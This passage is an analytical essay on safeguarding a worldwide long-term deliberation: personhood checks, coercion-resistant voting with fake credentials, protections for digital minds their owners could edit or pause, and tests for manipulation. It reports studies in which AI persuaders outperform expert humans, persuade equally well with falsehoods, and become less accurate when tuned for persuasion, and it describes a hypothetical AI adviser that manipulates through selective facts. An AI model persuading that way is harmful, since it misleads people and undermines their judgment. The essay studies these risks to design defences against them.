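A state register is the obvious starting point, since most governments already keep one. However, *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and that refugees in particular may struggle to get or keep one. Each register also covers only one country. EU rules require each person's digital identity data to be unique within a member state, which does not prevent someone with papers from two states from registering twice.

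A government could also add invented citizens to the roll. Random visits are a fairly cheap defence. If 1% of the names are false and inspectors try to find 1,000 people chosen at random from the roll, the chance that they miss every false name is about one in 23,000. If they find all 1,000, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the names are false. The visits would also give drafters the estimate they need for the threshold, provided that the government cannot choose whom the inspectors visit or hire people to pose as the invented citizens.

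Biometric checks compare a newcomer's iris, fingerprint or palm with those of everyone already enrolled. They can include people without identity documents, but they must be extraordinarily accurate. If a scanner wrongly matched two different people once in a billion comparisons, each newcomer would match about eight strangers by the time 8 billion people had enrolled. Officials would have to turn away honest people or make the matching stricter, which would let some cheats enrol twice. Adler and colleagues add that outsiders cannot easily verify that a scanner has no hidden back door. Porcelli reports that World, the best-known iris system, has by its own count verified about 18 million people, or about 0.2% of humanity.

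In a vouching network, existing members confirm that a newcomer is real. This is better evidence that someone exists than that she has joined only once, because people in separate circles may each vouch for her without knowing that others have. These networks have also stayed small. Ğ1, a currency that admits members by vouching, had 2,590 members in April 2020, according to *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025).

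Other systems require repeated human effort. Idena tested everyone at the same time, which met one of Douceur's conditions, but people rented their accounts to others who controlled them in bulk. *Proof of Commitment* (2026) proposes ongoing tasks that make it hard for one person to keep many identities active. It says these tasks cannot completely prevent people from selling or lending an identity, and may penalise people with unreliable internet access.

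| Check | How false entries get in | Who it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| State register | Officials invent people, or one person has papers from several states | Refugees and others without papers |
| Biometrics | Someone tampers with the scanner, or it misses a match | People whom the scanner reads poorly |
| Vouching | One person joins through separate circles, or cheats vouch for inventions | People with few connections |
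| Continuing effort | People sell or rent their identities | People with little time or poor internet access |

For a deliberation about humanity's future, it seems best to combine state registers where they are reliable, biometrics for people without papers, and random visits to test both. But defeating even a good check may cost less than the result is worth. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), a study of voting in blockchain organisations, concludes that personhood checks work only while false credentials cost more than control of the vote is worth. If 8 billion people split 51 to 49, a buyer could reverse the result by paying just over 80 million members of the majority $100 each to switch sides. That would total about $8 billion, which a large company could afford.

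### Proving personhood without giving a name

Officials who know every participant's name could leak it to someone making threats. Adler and colleagues propose *personhood credentials*, which let people prove online that they are human without showing who they are. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and neither the issuer nor the services that accept it can trace what the person does with it, even if they work together. One design works like this:

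1. The issuer checks that the applicant is a person who has not enrolled before. The applicant's device creates a pair of linked codes, keeps one secret, and adds the other to a public list.
2. When the person joins the deliberation, the device proves that it holds a secret code matching some entry on the list. The proof does not reveal which entry.
3. The device also combines the credential with the name of the deliberation to produce a pseudonym. It always produces the same pseudonym for the same deliberation, so officials notice if someone tries to register twice. It produces a different one for every other service, so nobody can link them.

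The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, partly to avoid giving one of them too much power, and accept that a person might then hold several credentials. That is reasonable for a discussion forum but dangerous for a vote. If there are three issuers, and 60 people register with one each while 40 opponents register with all three, the 40 opponents have 120 votes against 60. To prevent this, a deliberation would need either issuers that check for duplicates among themselves or a single issuer. A single issuer could deny credentials to dissidents or make extra ones for its friends.

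Privacy also makes lost credentials harder to replace. If a thief takes Ines's credential and the issuer has kept no record linking her to it, the issuer cannot tell which credential to cancel. Issuers can limit the damage by making credentials expire. In a long reflection, regular renewal would also remove people who had died, but each renewal would give a corrupt issuer another chance to exclude someone.

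Parts of this system already exist. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet, and Porcelli proposes an issuer that would check a person's wallet once and then give them a limited number of anonymous tokens. But the limit holds only if the wallet allows each person just one pseudonym with that issuer, and wallets do not yet do this. The tokens would also show only that a visitor to a website is linked to a real person. People could still let programs act for them and write everything posted under their names, so the tokens would not show whether people believe what they appear to say.

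The gap is even wider for digital minds. Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being, and their method relies on tests in the physical world that AI systems cannot pass. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) observes that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct from one another. It suggests identifying the underlying model, relying on a statement from the operator, or requiring a deposit. None of these looks adequate for such a high-stakes vote. Many independent minds might run on the same model, an operator who wanted extra votes could lie, and a rich faction could pay the deposits.

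### From the secret ballot to the fake credential

A voter who marks a ballot alone in a booth and drops it into a box of identical ballots cannot prove afterwards how she voted, so anyone who threatened her cannot tell whether she obeyed. The secrecy has to be compulsory, because if voters could choose to show their ballots, people making threats would order them to do so.

Voting from home removes the booth. Designers of online elections first tried to replace it with *receipt-freeness*, which means that a voter cannot prove how she voted even if she wants to. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, describe three attacks that receipt-freeness does not stop:

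- **Randomisation:** the attacker makes voters submit random ballots. If he does this in a district that mostly opposes him, he cancels many opposing votes without knowing how anyone voted.
- **Forced abstention:** he orders people not to vote, and checks the public record of who did.
- **Simulation:** he demands the secret code that a voter uses to identify herself, and votes in her place.

Forced abstention shows how the two aims of this part of the charter conflict. A public list of everyone who voted helps outsiders to detect false votes, but it also shows an attacker who disobeyed him. Juels and colleagues call a system *coercion-resistant* if the attacker cannot tell whether a voter has complied with any of these demands. They achieve this with a credential that voters can fake. Suppose that Otto threatens Ines:

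1. Before the election, Ines registers in private and receives a secret number. Officials publish an encrypted version of it beside her name on the roll.
2. Otto demands the number. Ines makes up another one that looks just as genuine and gives it to him.
3. Otto casts a vote with the fake number. The system accepts it without any warning.
4. Ines later votes with her real number over a connection that hides who she is.
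5. Officials shuffle the ballots and compare the encrypted numbers on them with those on the roll, without decrypting either. Otto's ballot matches nothing, so they leave it out of the count.

Otto can see how many ballots the officials rejected, but not which ones. Other people must submit some fake ballots too, because he would know that his vote had counted if the total were zero, and might realize that Ines had deceived him if it were one. He also gains nothing by ordering her not to vote, because he can't tell from the record whether she did.

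The method needs an honest registrar, a registration that nobody can watch, an anonymous connection for voting and an honest majority among the officials who count the votes. A worldwide vote would need a faster version than the original, in which the counting work grows with the square of the number of voters. With 8 billion voters, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ comparisons, which would take about 2,000 years at a billion a second.

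### Whether people can use a fake credential

Trusting the registrar to be honest is a large assumption, because a corrupt one could keep the real credentials and give voters only fakes. Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024), in *E-Vote Your Conscience*, tested a registration machine that lets voters detect this. To make a real credential, the machine first prints a code and a symbol, and the voter then chooses an envelope with that symbol and scans it. Because the machine must print its code before the envelope is scanned, it cannot prepare a false proof to fit the envelope's code. To make a fake, the voter scans an envelope first, and the machine then prints a false proof that looks valid.

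The two papers look equally genuine afterwards. Only the voter knows whether the printed code or the envelope came first for each one. She marks the real one in a way she will remember and can hand the other to someone who threatens her.

The researchers recruited 150 people in a park in Boston and had them register and vote in a mock election. Of the 120 who learned about fake credentials, 96% understood what they were for, and 53% said they would make one in a real election. About 22% had experienced coercion or vote-buying or knew of a case. But 10% mistakenly voted with a fake credential.

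That error rate could decide a close vote. Suppose one side leads 51 to 49, and only its members feel threatened enough to make fake credentials. If 53% of them do so and 10% of those vote with the wrong credential, that side loses about 2.7 votes and the result becomes 48.3 to 49. The participants voted shortly after registering, and people who had to remember for ten years which paper was real might make more mistakes.

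Estonia's online elections use a simpler method. A voter who casts a vote under threat can replace it by voting again later. Otto can defeat this by watching Ines until the polls close or keeping the device she votes with. A deliberation with no urgent deadline could make this harder by having officials secretly draw the closing day from the next 1,000 days. Otto would then have to control Ines for the whole period to be sure that her last vote was the one he wanted.

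### Why a debate is harder to protect than a vote

Juels and colleagues exclude elections that allow write-in votes. If officials published the names written in, a coercer could order a voter to write in random letters and then look for them in the results. Finding them would show the coercer that the voter had obeyed and wasted their vote.

Almost every contribution to a deliberation is free text, like a write-in vote. Otto can tell Ines to publish an argument for his side that includes an odd phrase, and then search for the phrase. A fake credential does not solve this problem. If officials hide what she posts with it, Otto will notice that it is missing. If they publish it, other participants will read an argument that she made under threat. Officials can secretly leave a ballot out of the count, but an argument has no effect unless people see it.

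Ines could argue for Otto's side in public and vote against it in secret. That protects her own vote but not the debate. Suppose that 40 people favour going to other star systems, 40 favour waiting and 20 are undecided. If threats make 20 of those who favour waiting argue for going, the undecided hear 60 people argue for going and only 20 for waiting. This may persuade some of them to vote for going, so the threats can affect the vote even though the ballots are secret.

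Publishing arguments without saying who made them, or how many people support them, would reduce this effect. Editors could also rewrite each contribution in plain language to remove phrases that serve as secret signals. But readers could then no longer question an author or judge her record, and an editor could quietly weaken arguments he disliked. Editors from opposing sides could check one another's versions.

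Participants are also harder to protect in a long deliberation. A participant who keeps one pseudonym can build a reputation, but a single leak then exposes everything she has ever said. If the chance of a leak is 1% a year, it reaches almost 40% over 50 years. A new pseudonym every year would limit each leak to a year's contributions, but she would lose her reputation with each change. People also change jobs, fall ill and have children in that time, so somebody who cannot threaten Ines today may be able to do so later.

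Value extrapolation removes the public debate, but it also stops people from hiding what they want. If a machine reads Ines's wishes from a model of her mind, she can't give it false ones. This protects her against some threats, because Otto gains nothing by forcing her to say something she does not believe. But if he can see her individual results, he can punish her for what she wants, and she may try to change her wishes out of fear. The machine should therefore release only the combined result.

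Even the secret ballot and the fake credential may not be enough, because both depend on Otto being unable to find out whether Ines would obey him in private. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI that could infer someone's inner thoughts and personality from her public behaviour. If Otto could use such an AI to predict reliably whether Ines would obey, he would no longer need to see her ballot.

### Participants whose owners can switch them off

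Pia is a digital mind who runs on a company's computers and has a vote in the deliberation. The company can read her memory, so it knows which of her credentials is real. It can copy her just before the vote, watch how the copy votes, and edit or delete her if it dislikes the result. It could also pause her until the polls close.

Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could imprison, alter or kill digital minds inside a computer without anyone outside noticing, and that attackers could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its weaknesses. The company could try a different threat on each of 1,000 copies of Pia and then use the most effective threat on her, and she would have no memory of the other 999.

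To find out whether Pia is free, officials would have to look at who can alter her, who can stop her and who pays for her computing. They cannot rely on asking her, because the company may have edited her answer. Separate custodians could hold the keys needed to change her mind. If each custodian has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, and any change needs the agreement of three out of five, the risk that enough of them are corrupt is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single custodian. Five offices of one company would not offer this protection, because they would not be independent.

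Keys cannot stop whoever controls the electricity from pausing Pia. She would need up-to-date backups elsewhere and a right to be restarted there. The rules must also cover what happens to her vote while she is paused. If her vote lapses, the company can silence her by switching her off. If her last vote stands, the company can wait until she votes as it wishes and then switch her off. The safest rule is probably to delay the count until independent custodians have restarted her, with a time limit so that nobody can block a decision forever.

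To detect editing, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state of a digital mind could review later changes and veto them. Custodians could wake a copy of Pia as she was when the roll closed and show her what had changed. She might notice a sudden loyalty to the company that would not seem strange to the present Pia. But the earlier Pia might also veto views that the later one reached through honest thought, so the veto should cover only direct changes to her code or memory. It also can't help if the company edited her before the first state was saved.

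These protections would have to last as long as the deliberation. The reader of the Forethought essay who warned that owners could take control of reflective AIs also argued that, given enough time, someone would almost certainly get hold of the keys and do so. This argument holds only if the annual risk doesn't keep falling, but a constant risk of one in 10,000 a year would give about a 63% chance of at least one theft over 10,000 years. Replacing the keys regularly and dividing digital minds among many custodians would limit the damage from any one theft.

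Until Pia meets conditions like these, counting her vote would in effect give the company another one, however strong the case for giving copies and other digital minds a vote. But if captive minds' votes are suspended, a company that expects a million of its digital minds to vote against it can remove those votes by keeping the minds captive. A charter that suspends captive minds' votes should therefore oblige someone to free them, and should restore their votes as soon as they are free.

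### Rules that weaken threats

A threat works only if the victim has something to lose and the person making it can check whether she obeyed. Guaranteed subsistence reduces what she can lose. Ines would receive food, housing and medical care whatever she said, and Pia would receive enough computing power to keep running at a reasonable speed. This would weaken an employer's threats but not a violent partner's. It would also give power to whoever provided the support, so the support should be automatic, and officials should have no discretion to stop it.

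Bostrom and Shulman note that once people can copy digital minds cheaply, a universal income requires limits on reproduction in the short run. If a population of digital minds doubled every month, a fund supporting them all would need more than 1,000 times as much money after ten months. A charter could guarantee support for everyone on the roll and make the creators of later minds pay for them, as long as the creators could not withdraw the money as punishment.

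Private channels make it harder for a coercer to check whether a victim obeyed. Participants should be able to register, vote and report threats where nobody can watch them. They should also have an ordinary reason to go there, because a special visit would reveal that a victim had asked for help. Human participants could do all of this at a regular medical appointment. Digital minds would need time on computers that their owners could not inspect.

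A right to leave lets people escape a group or owner that controls them. It should include a right to return with the same vote, or someone could permanently drive opponents out of the deliberation. Even temporary departures can affect the result, because a threshold that guards against false entries becomes harder to reach when genuine voters stay away. For Pia, leaving means moving to another host and having the original company delete every copy of her it still holds. She could not easily verify the deletion, and the company could use any copy it kept to coerce her.

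A ban on selling votes is hard to enforce when buyers and sellers both want the deal. It works much better alongside fake credentials, whose votes aren't counted. If sellers offer nine fakes for every real credential, and a buyer can't tell them apart before or after the count, each one gives him a tenth of a vote on average, and he may decide not to buy. The ban should also cover lending credentials and paying people not to take part.

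Participants also need a way to withdraw statements they made under threat. Ines should be able to mark an old argument as no longer hers without explaining why, because an explanation might tell Otto that she had reported him. But Otto could also force her to retract an honest argument, so retractions should take effect only after a delay, during which she can cancel them through a private channel. People who have read a retracted argument may still remember it, so a retraction can help most if officials tell them about it while they can still change their votes.

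## Separating fair argument from manipulation

If Otto threatens Ines into making an argument, she can withdraw it because she never believed it. But if he changes her mind instead, she will see no reason to withdraw it.

Moral deliberation exists to change people's minds, so a charter can't forbid people to change one another's. Campaigners against slavery had to persuade people who thought it normal, and they often appealed to feelings as well as facts. The broad definition of manipulation that Baum uses does not separate fair influence from unfair, so the charter's drafters must do this while people still disagree about which conclusions are right.

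### An adviser that never lies

Suppose Otto stops threatening Ines and pays for an AI adviser to discuss with her whether to settle other star systems now. There are 100 relevant facts of equal weight, 50 in favour of going and 50 in favour of waiting. The adviser tells her ten of the facts in favour of going. It begins with the danger of asteroids because a flood destroyed her childhood home. Her neighbour Tomas, who worries about overcrowding, hears a different ten in a different order.

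Ines starts out undecided, at 50%. Suppose each fact in favour of going should raise the odds in favour by a fifth if she hears it from an impartial source. Ten such facts multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, which raises her confidence to 86%. Hearing all 100 facts would have left her at 50%, because the 50 on each side cancel out. If she knew how the adviser chose its facts, she would learn almost nothing from the ten, since anyone with 50 to choose from can find ten.

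### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) groups most accounts of manipulation into three families, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

Taken literally, "bypassing reason" covers little besides subliminal advertising, if that worked as people imagine. Ines thinks carefully about every fact, so the adviser would not be manipulating her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more loosely, as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. By that definition the adviser does manipulate Ines, because she cannot see the 90 facts it left out. But the definition misses nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to overlook. It might also stop applying once the adviser announced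 that it was choosing facts to persuade her, even if the announcement made no difference to her reaction.

Moti Gorin's account fits the adviser better. He describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the target keeps reasoning. The adviser picks facts for their effect on Ines and would have picked others if they had moved her more. But reasons may be moral or prudential, objective or subjective, and Gorin's account needs to specify which ones count. People deliberating about values disagree about this. A priest who tells Ines that God forbids leaving Earth is giving her a reason he considers decisive but an atheist wouldn't accept as a reason at all.

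Trickery accounts of manipulation start from deception, but several also cover people who tell no lies. In a 1996 paper, Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A false belief falls short, and so does attention fixed on something less relevant to the choice. The adviser manipulates Ines on this account, because it fixes her attention on asteroids and leads her to treat a partisan selection as a fair sample.

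Philosophers who favour this approach disagree about who sets the ideals. If the ideals are the influencer's own, Otto is innocent as long as he believes those ten facts matter most. If they are objective, officials must know how much attention each fact deserves before they can find anyone guilty, and working that out is a large part of the deliberation's purpose.

On the pressure account, manipulation attaches a penalty to refusing, but a milder one than coercion does. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are the clearest cases. The adviser passes, because Ines faces no penalty for disagreeing with it. It might fail after ten years if she has come to see it as a friend and it turns cold whenever she speaks in favour of waiting. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave a similar example in 1986, in which a patient who is not convinced that he needs a drug takes it because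 his doctor will be upset if he refuses.

Some accounts of manipulation require intentions that an AI adviser may not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that increase some target, such as votes for a candidate. It could settle on tactics that we would call manipulative in a person, although nobody chose them. Michael Klenk's account covers this case, because he defines manipulation as influencing someone while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to them. Officials could apply his account by inspecting what the adviser's designers rewarded it for, without having to establish its intentions. If they rewarded it only for winning agreement, it disregards reasons in Klenk's sense.

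Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation covers every case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against it, thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose. A charter could follow him by naming particular practices, such as hidden selection of facts, emotional blackmail, and rewarding advisers only for agreement. But people will invent practices not on the list, so officials also need a test for new ones.

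### Asking the person

Officials could ask whether Ines would object if she knew exactly how the adviser had changed her mind. She would probably object to its leaving out 90 facts and using the flood to choose its opening, but not to a friend lending her the best book on the subject.

Her answer may depend on when they ask. If the adviser has already convinced her that settling space is urgent, she may forgive it for hurrying her along. It would be better to describe the method to people who have not yet met the adviser, without saying which side it helped. Even then, people may object to fair influence. A smoker might be embarrassed to learn that a picture of a diseased lung had changed her mind, but such warnings do not seem manipulative.

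Another test is whether Ines's earlier self would have approved of the method. Before the deliberation starts, she might agree to read her opponents' best books but refuse to take any drug that makes people more trusting. She should judge only the methods, because she cannot know in advance where a fair process will lead. An advantage of this test is that she answers before the adviser has influenced her.

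The earlier self may still be ignorant or prejudiced. A man brought up to despise foreigners might refuse to live among them, even though doing so might cure his prejudice. People also cannot approve methods that nobody has invented yet. If they consent in general terms, for example by asking for help to become wiser, an adviser could use that consent to justify almost anything.

### Why approval afterwards proves little

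Asking Ines a year later whether she is glad she changed her mind would not show whether she was manipulated, because successful manipulation also produces approval. Suppose fair argument converts 500 people, manipulation converts another 500, and 95% of each group say they are glad. Officials could not tell the two groups apart from these answers.

Licensing advisers by their approval ratings would make things worse, because the ratings would favour thorough manipulators, who leave people grateful, over clumsy ones, who leave people with doubts. For example, a pill that made Ines completely loyal to Otto would also make her glad she had taken it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people may adopt new motives without foreseeing the drawbacks, and that those motives may then make them unwilling to reverse the change.

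Regret is more informative than approval, because a manipulator normally tries to prevent regret. If many of an adviser's former users say it misled them, officials have a reason to investigate, although a rival could have talked those users into that view.

### Testing a technique on false conclusions

Officials can test a persuasion technique without relying on the listener's own verdict by checking whether it works equally well for false conclusions. They choose questions with known answers and randomly assign the adviser to argue for the right answer or a wrong one. If the adviser convinces 60% of listeners either way, their agreement is no evidence that the adviser is right. If the adviser convinces 60% when right and 20% when wrong, listeners are three times as likely to be convinced of a true conclusion as a false one, so their agreement is some evidence that the conclusion is true.

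Persuasion techniques are hard to test on questions about values, because those questions have no agreed answers. Even moral claims that nearly everyone now rejects are risky test cases, since officials in ancient Athens would have marked "slavery is acceptable" as true. It is safer to test techniques on factual questions, and to assume that a technique that easily misleads people about facts can also mislead them about values. The standard should be relative, since eloquence helps every side to some extent. Compared with a plain written list of the same arguments, a technique might pass if it helped true conclusions more than false ones.

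### AI against expert persuaders

AI systems are already more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in typed conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved participants' ratings than the control conversation did.

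| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had advantages that few persuaders have. All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. 43 of them returned for coaching and spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations, but they remained less persuasive than the AI. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

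A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Eighteen canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, competed with an AI to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p, compared with the control conversation.

The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

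The quality of the claims mattered much less. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of false claims was barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up. These are only associations, because the researchers did not randomly assign persuaders to lie. They still suggest that this kind of persuasion would do badly on the test of false conclusions, and that listeners' impressions would not reveal the problem.

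### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on what makes an AI persuasive, in which 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. A model told to supply facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could.

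Extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In one method, the model produced at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would change the listener's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Rules that applied only to the biggest AI companies would therefore leave many persuasive models unregulated.

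Tailoring the conversation to the listener added only about 0.4 points on average, and no tailoring method added more than one point. On this evidence, Otto's adviser would persuade Ines more by giving her 40 facts than by choosing ten to suit her. But the models in the experiments had little information about their listeners beyond their starting opinion, a short explanation of it, and details such as age and party. An adviser that had talked to Ines every day for ten years would have far more information about her.

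Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. Designers who reward a system for winning agreement may therefore unintentionally get falsehoods. The trade-off does not appear in every comparison, since some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate.

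AI persuasion also works in real elections. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Conversations of three to five rounds with an AI changed people's preferences by more than political advertising usually does, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that AIs were equally persuasive whether they told the truth or lied.

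Telling a model to be truthful doesn't solve the problem either. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a comment on the election study by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who point out that a model under such instructions can still spread more inaccuracies on one side than the other, because of imbalances in its information. Even a perfectly accurate model could do what Otto's adviser does to Ines.

### AI as a mediator

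An AI can also help a group argue without taking a side itself. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle describes an ideal in which people yield only to the "unforced force of the better argument", and observes that it works only if they can consider reliable information about many positions. The phrase comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Researchers at Google DeepMind named the Habermas Machine after him and described it in *Science* in 2024.

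Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question. A machine drafts several statements that the group might accept, predicts how each member would rank them, and presents the likely winner. The members criticise that statement, and the machine revises it. In experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

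A machine mediator could make a worldwide deliberation much more practical, because human mediators could not serve billions of people. But it looks for wording that people will endorse, and their agreement is not evidence of fairness, because they might endorse a statement either because it is wise or because it hides what they disagree about. A mediator that drafts every statement could also move the group without anyone noticing. If each round moved the group 1% of the remaining distance towards a view its drafts favoured, the group would cover 63% of the original distance in 100 rounds.

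### From fourteen minutes to many years

No experiment has lasted nearly as long as a long reflection would. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments gave new ratings five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

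The drop is reassuring if people meet such an AI once, but participants in a long reflection might talk to one every day. If each conversation permanently shifted someone by 1.9 points and the shifts added up, 26 conversations would move them almost 50 points on a 100-point scale. If later conversations added nothing to the first shift, the total would stay at about two points. The researchers leave open whether the effects add up.

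The participants also talked to strangers about public policy, and had volunteered for paid studies. People may guard their deepest values more firmly than their opinions on policy, or they may trust an adviser they have known for years more than they trust a stranger. In a deliberation they would also hear replies from the other side, which might cancel much of the effect. The fading has a possible drawback too, because people may forget sound arguments as quickly as misleading ones, and those in a long deliberation need to remember what they learn.

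### Disclosure and equal access to advisers

A charter could make every adviser disclose who pays for it and what its designers rewarded it for. Disclosure is easy to require and interferes little with free argument, but a warning alone does not protect people. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them and were still persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.

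Ines would gain more from seeing the facts the adviser left out. A rule could require each adviser to link its case to a public register of the strongest points on all sides. But whoever edits the register would then choose what it includes, and Ines may not read as many as 100 facts. Letting each side write its own part, within a length limit, could reduce both problems.

Giving everyone an equally capable adviser would stop the rich from buying better persuasion, but it would leave the companies that supply the advisers with great power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could still favor some sides of a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

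Drafters must also say what "equal" means. If each participant gets one adviser to speak for them, and 60 people favour going while 40 favour waiting, undecided people will hear the larger side more often. If each position gets one adviser, a faction can gain extra advisers by splitting its position into several, much as it could win some elections by proposing duplicate options.

### Guardian AIs and limits on exposure

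Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people might have to use guardian AIs when they deal with extremely persuasive systems. A guardian could read each message before the user did, check its claims, and tell the user what the message left out. Unlike human fact-checkers, it could work as fast as the persuader.

The greatest danger is that all the guardians share the same bias. Suppose that people would split 51 to 49 in favour of waiting, and that guardians change one opinion in fifty. If their errors are random, waiting loses about 1.02 points and gains 0.98, so it still leads. If every error favours going, waiting falls to 49.98 and loses. No single user would notice anything odd, because 49 out of 50 would keep their opinion. Using guardians from separately owned companies might not prevent this, because the companies could train them on the same texts.

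Bostrom and Shulman add that people may find it hard to verify that an AI is trustworthy even when it is, especially if it can think strategically. They suggest that each person could rely on an authority that can check one guardian, and that agreement between guardians checked by different authorities would then carry weight. Some believers might reject any guardian that contradicted a core doctrine and demand one built to share their faith. Participants should therefore approve the method for building guardians before they know what the guardians will conclude.

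Limits on exposure don't require anyone to decide which arguments are fair. Since limiting an AI to human speed and length removed its advantage over coached debaters, a charter could impose a similar cap. The cap would also reduce how much people could learn from an honest adviser in one conversation. It would not limit reach, because one system could hold millions of slow conversations at once, each as persuasive as a session with an elite debater. The cap would have to depend on the listener's speed, because a 92-second pause would feel longer than a day to a digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human.

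Because persuasion fades, a quiet period before each vote could reduce the effect of manipulation. If advisers had to stop ten months before the vote, most of their measured effect might disappear. The effect of good arguments made by people might disappear too, and participants would vote remembering less of what they had learned. Written summaries from every side could remain available during the quiet period, but they would allow some persuasion to continue.

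### Separate groups and randomised order

Drafters could randomly divide the participants into groups that do not communicate, and compare their conclusions. Suppose ten groups use AI adviser A and ten use AI adviser B. If eight of the first ten choose one option and only two of the second ten do, the advisers are probably determining the outcome. The comparison would not show which adviser was misleading people, or whether both were. If all 20 groups agreed, a sound argument or a bias shared by both advisers could be the reason, so a few groups should deliberate without AI.

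Separating groups is also risky, because a small isolated group can fall under the influence of one forceful member, and groups kept apart for generations could become hostile factions. Separating them for limited periods, then having them openly debate why they disagreed, would reduce both risks. But once the groups have talked, their conclusions are no longer independent, so officials can't repeat the comparison with the same people.

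The order of arguments matters even to experts. In a 2012 article in *Mind & Language*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order of hypothetical cases changed professional philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers then endorsed. A fair-minded person can therefore reach different values from the same material, depending on what she read first.

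Arguments have to come in some order, but that doesn't excuse an organiser for choosing an order that favours one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of framing with the example of a man on a crowded train who uses the inevitable bumping as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The shove is still wrong, even though he couldn't have avoided bumping into people.

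Randomising the order in which each person hears the arguments prevents the organiser from choosing it. Suppose that 53% of people favour going if they hear the case for going before the case for waiting, and 47% do if they hear the case for waiting before the case for going. An organiser who sets one order for everyone can pick the winner, while random orders produce a roughly even split. The difference between the two groups also shows how much order affects the result.

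Randomising the order of arguments balances the effects of order across a group, but each person's view still depends on the order they happened to get. It doesn't change which arguments are included, and it can make a subject harder to follow if one idea builds on another. It also works poorly over long periods, because a society's first conclusions influence which questions it studies next, and nobody can rerun its history in a different order.

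A machine that uses value extrapolation to work out what Ines would want if she knew more must give its model of her the facts in some order, so it is in the same position as Otto's adviser. But it could, in principle, rerun the extrapolation for each person using different orders. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, and running a random thousand would show whether the order matters. If Ines wants to go in half of the runs and wants to wait in the other half, she has no single extrapolated view. The charter would need a rule for whether to split her vote or leave it uncast.

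### Approval by an earlier self

For digital minds such as Pia, officials can ask the earlier self directly by waking the saved copy, which Bostrom and Shulman would allow to veto her owner's edits. Gradual change can defeat this check. If the edits shift Pia's opinion by one point a year on a 100-point scale, and custodians always wake the copy from the year before, each copy sees a trivial difference and approves. After 60 years Pia has moved 60 points, and no copy has objected. The copy from the first year would see the whole change, but might reject what Pia had honestly learned along with the edits. Custodians could wake both the first copy and the most recent one, and open an inquiry if the two disagreed, instead of giving either an automatic veto.

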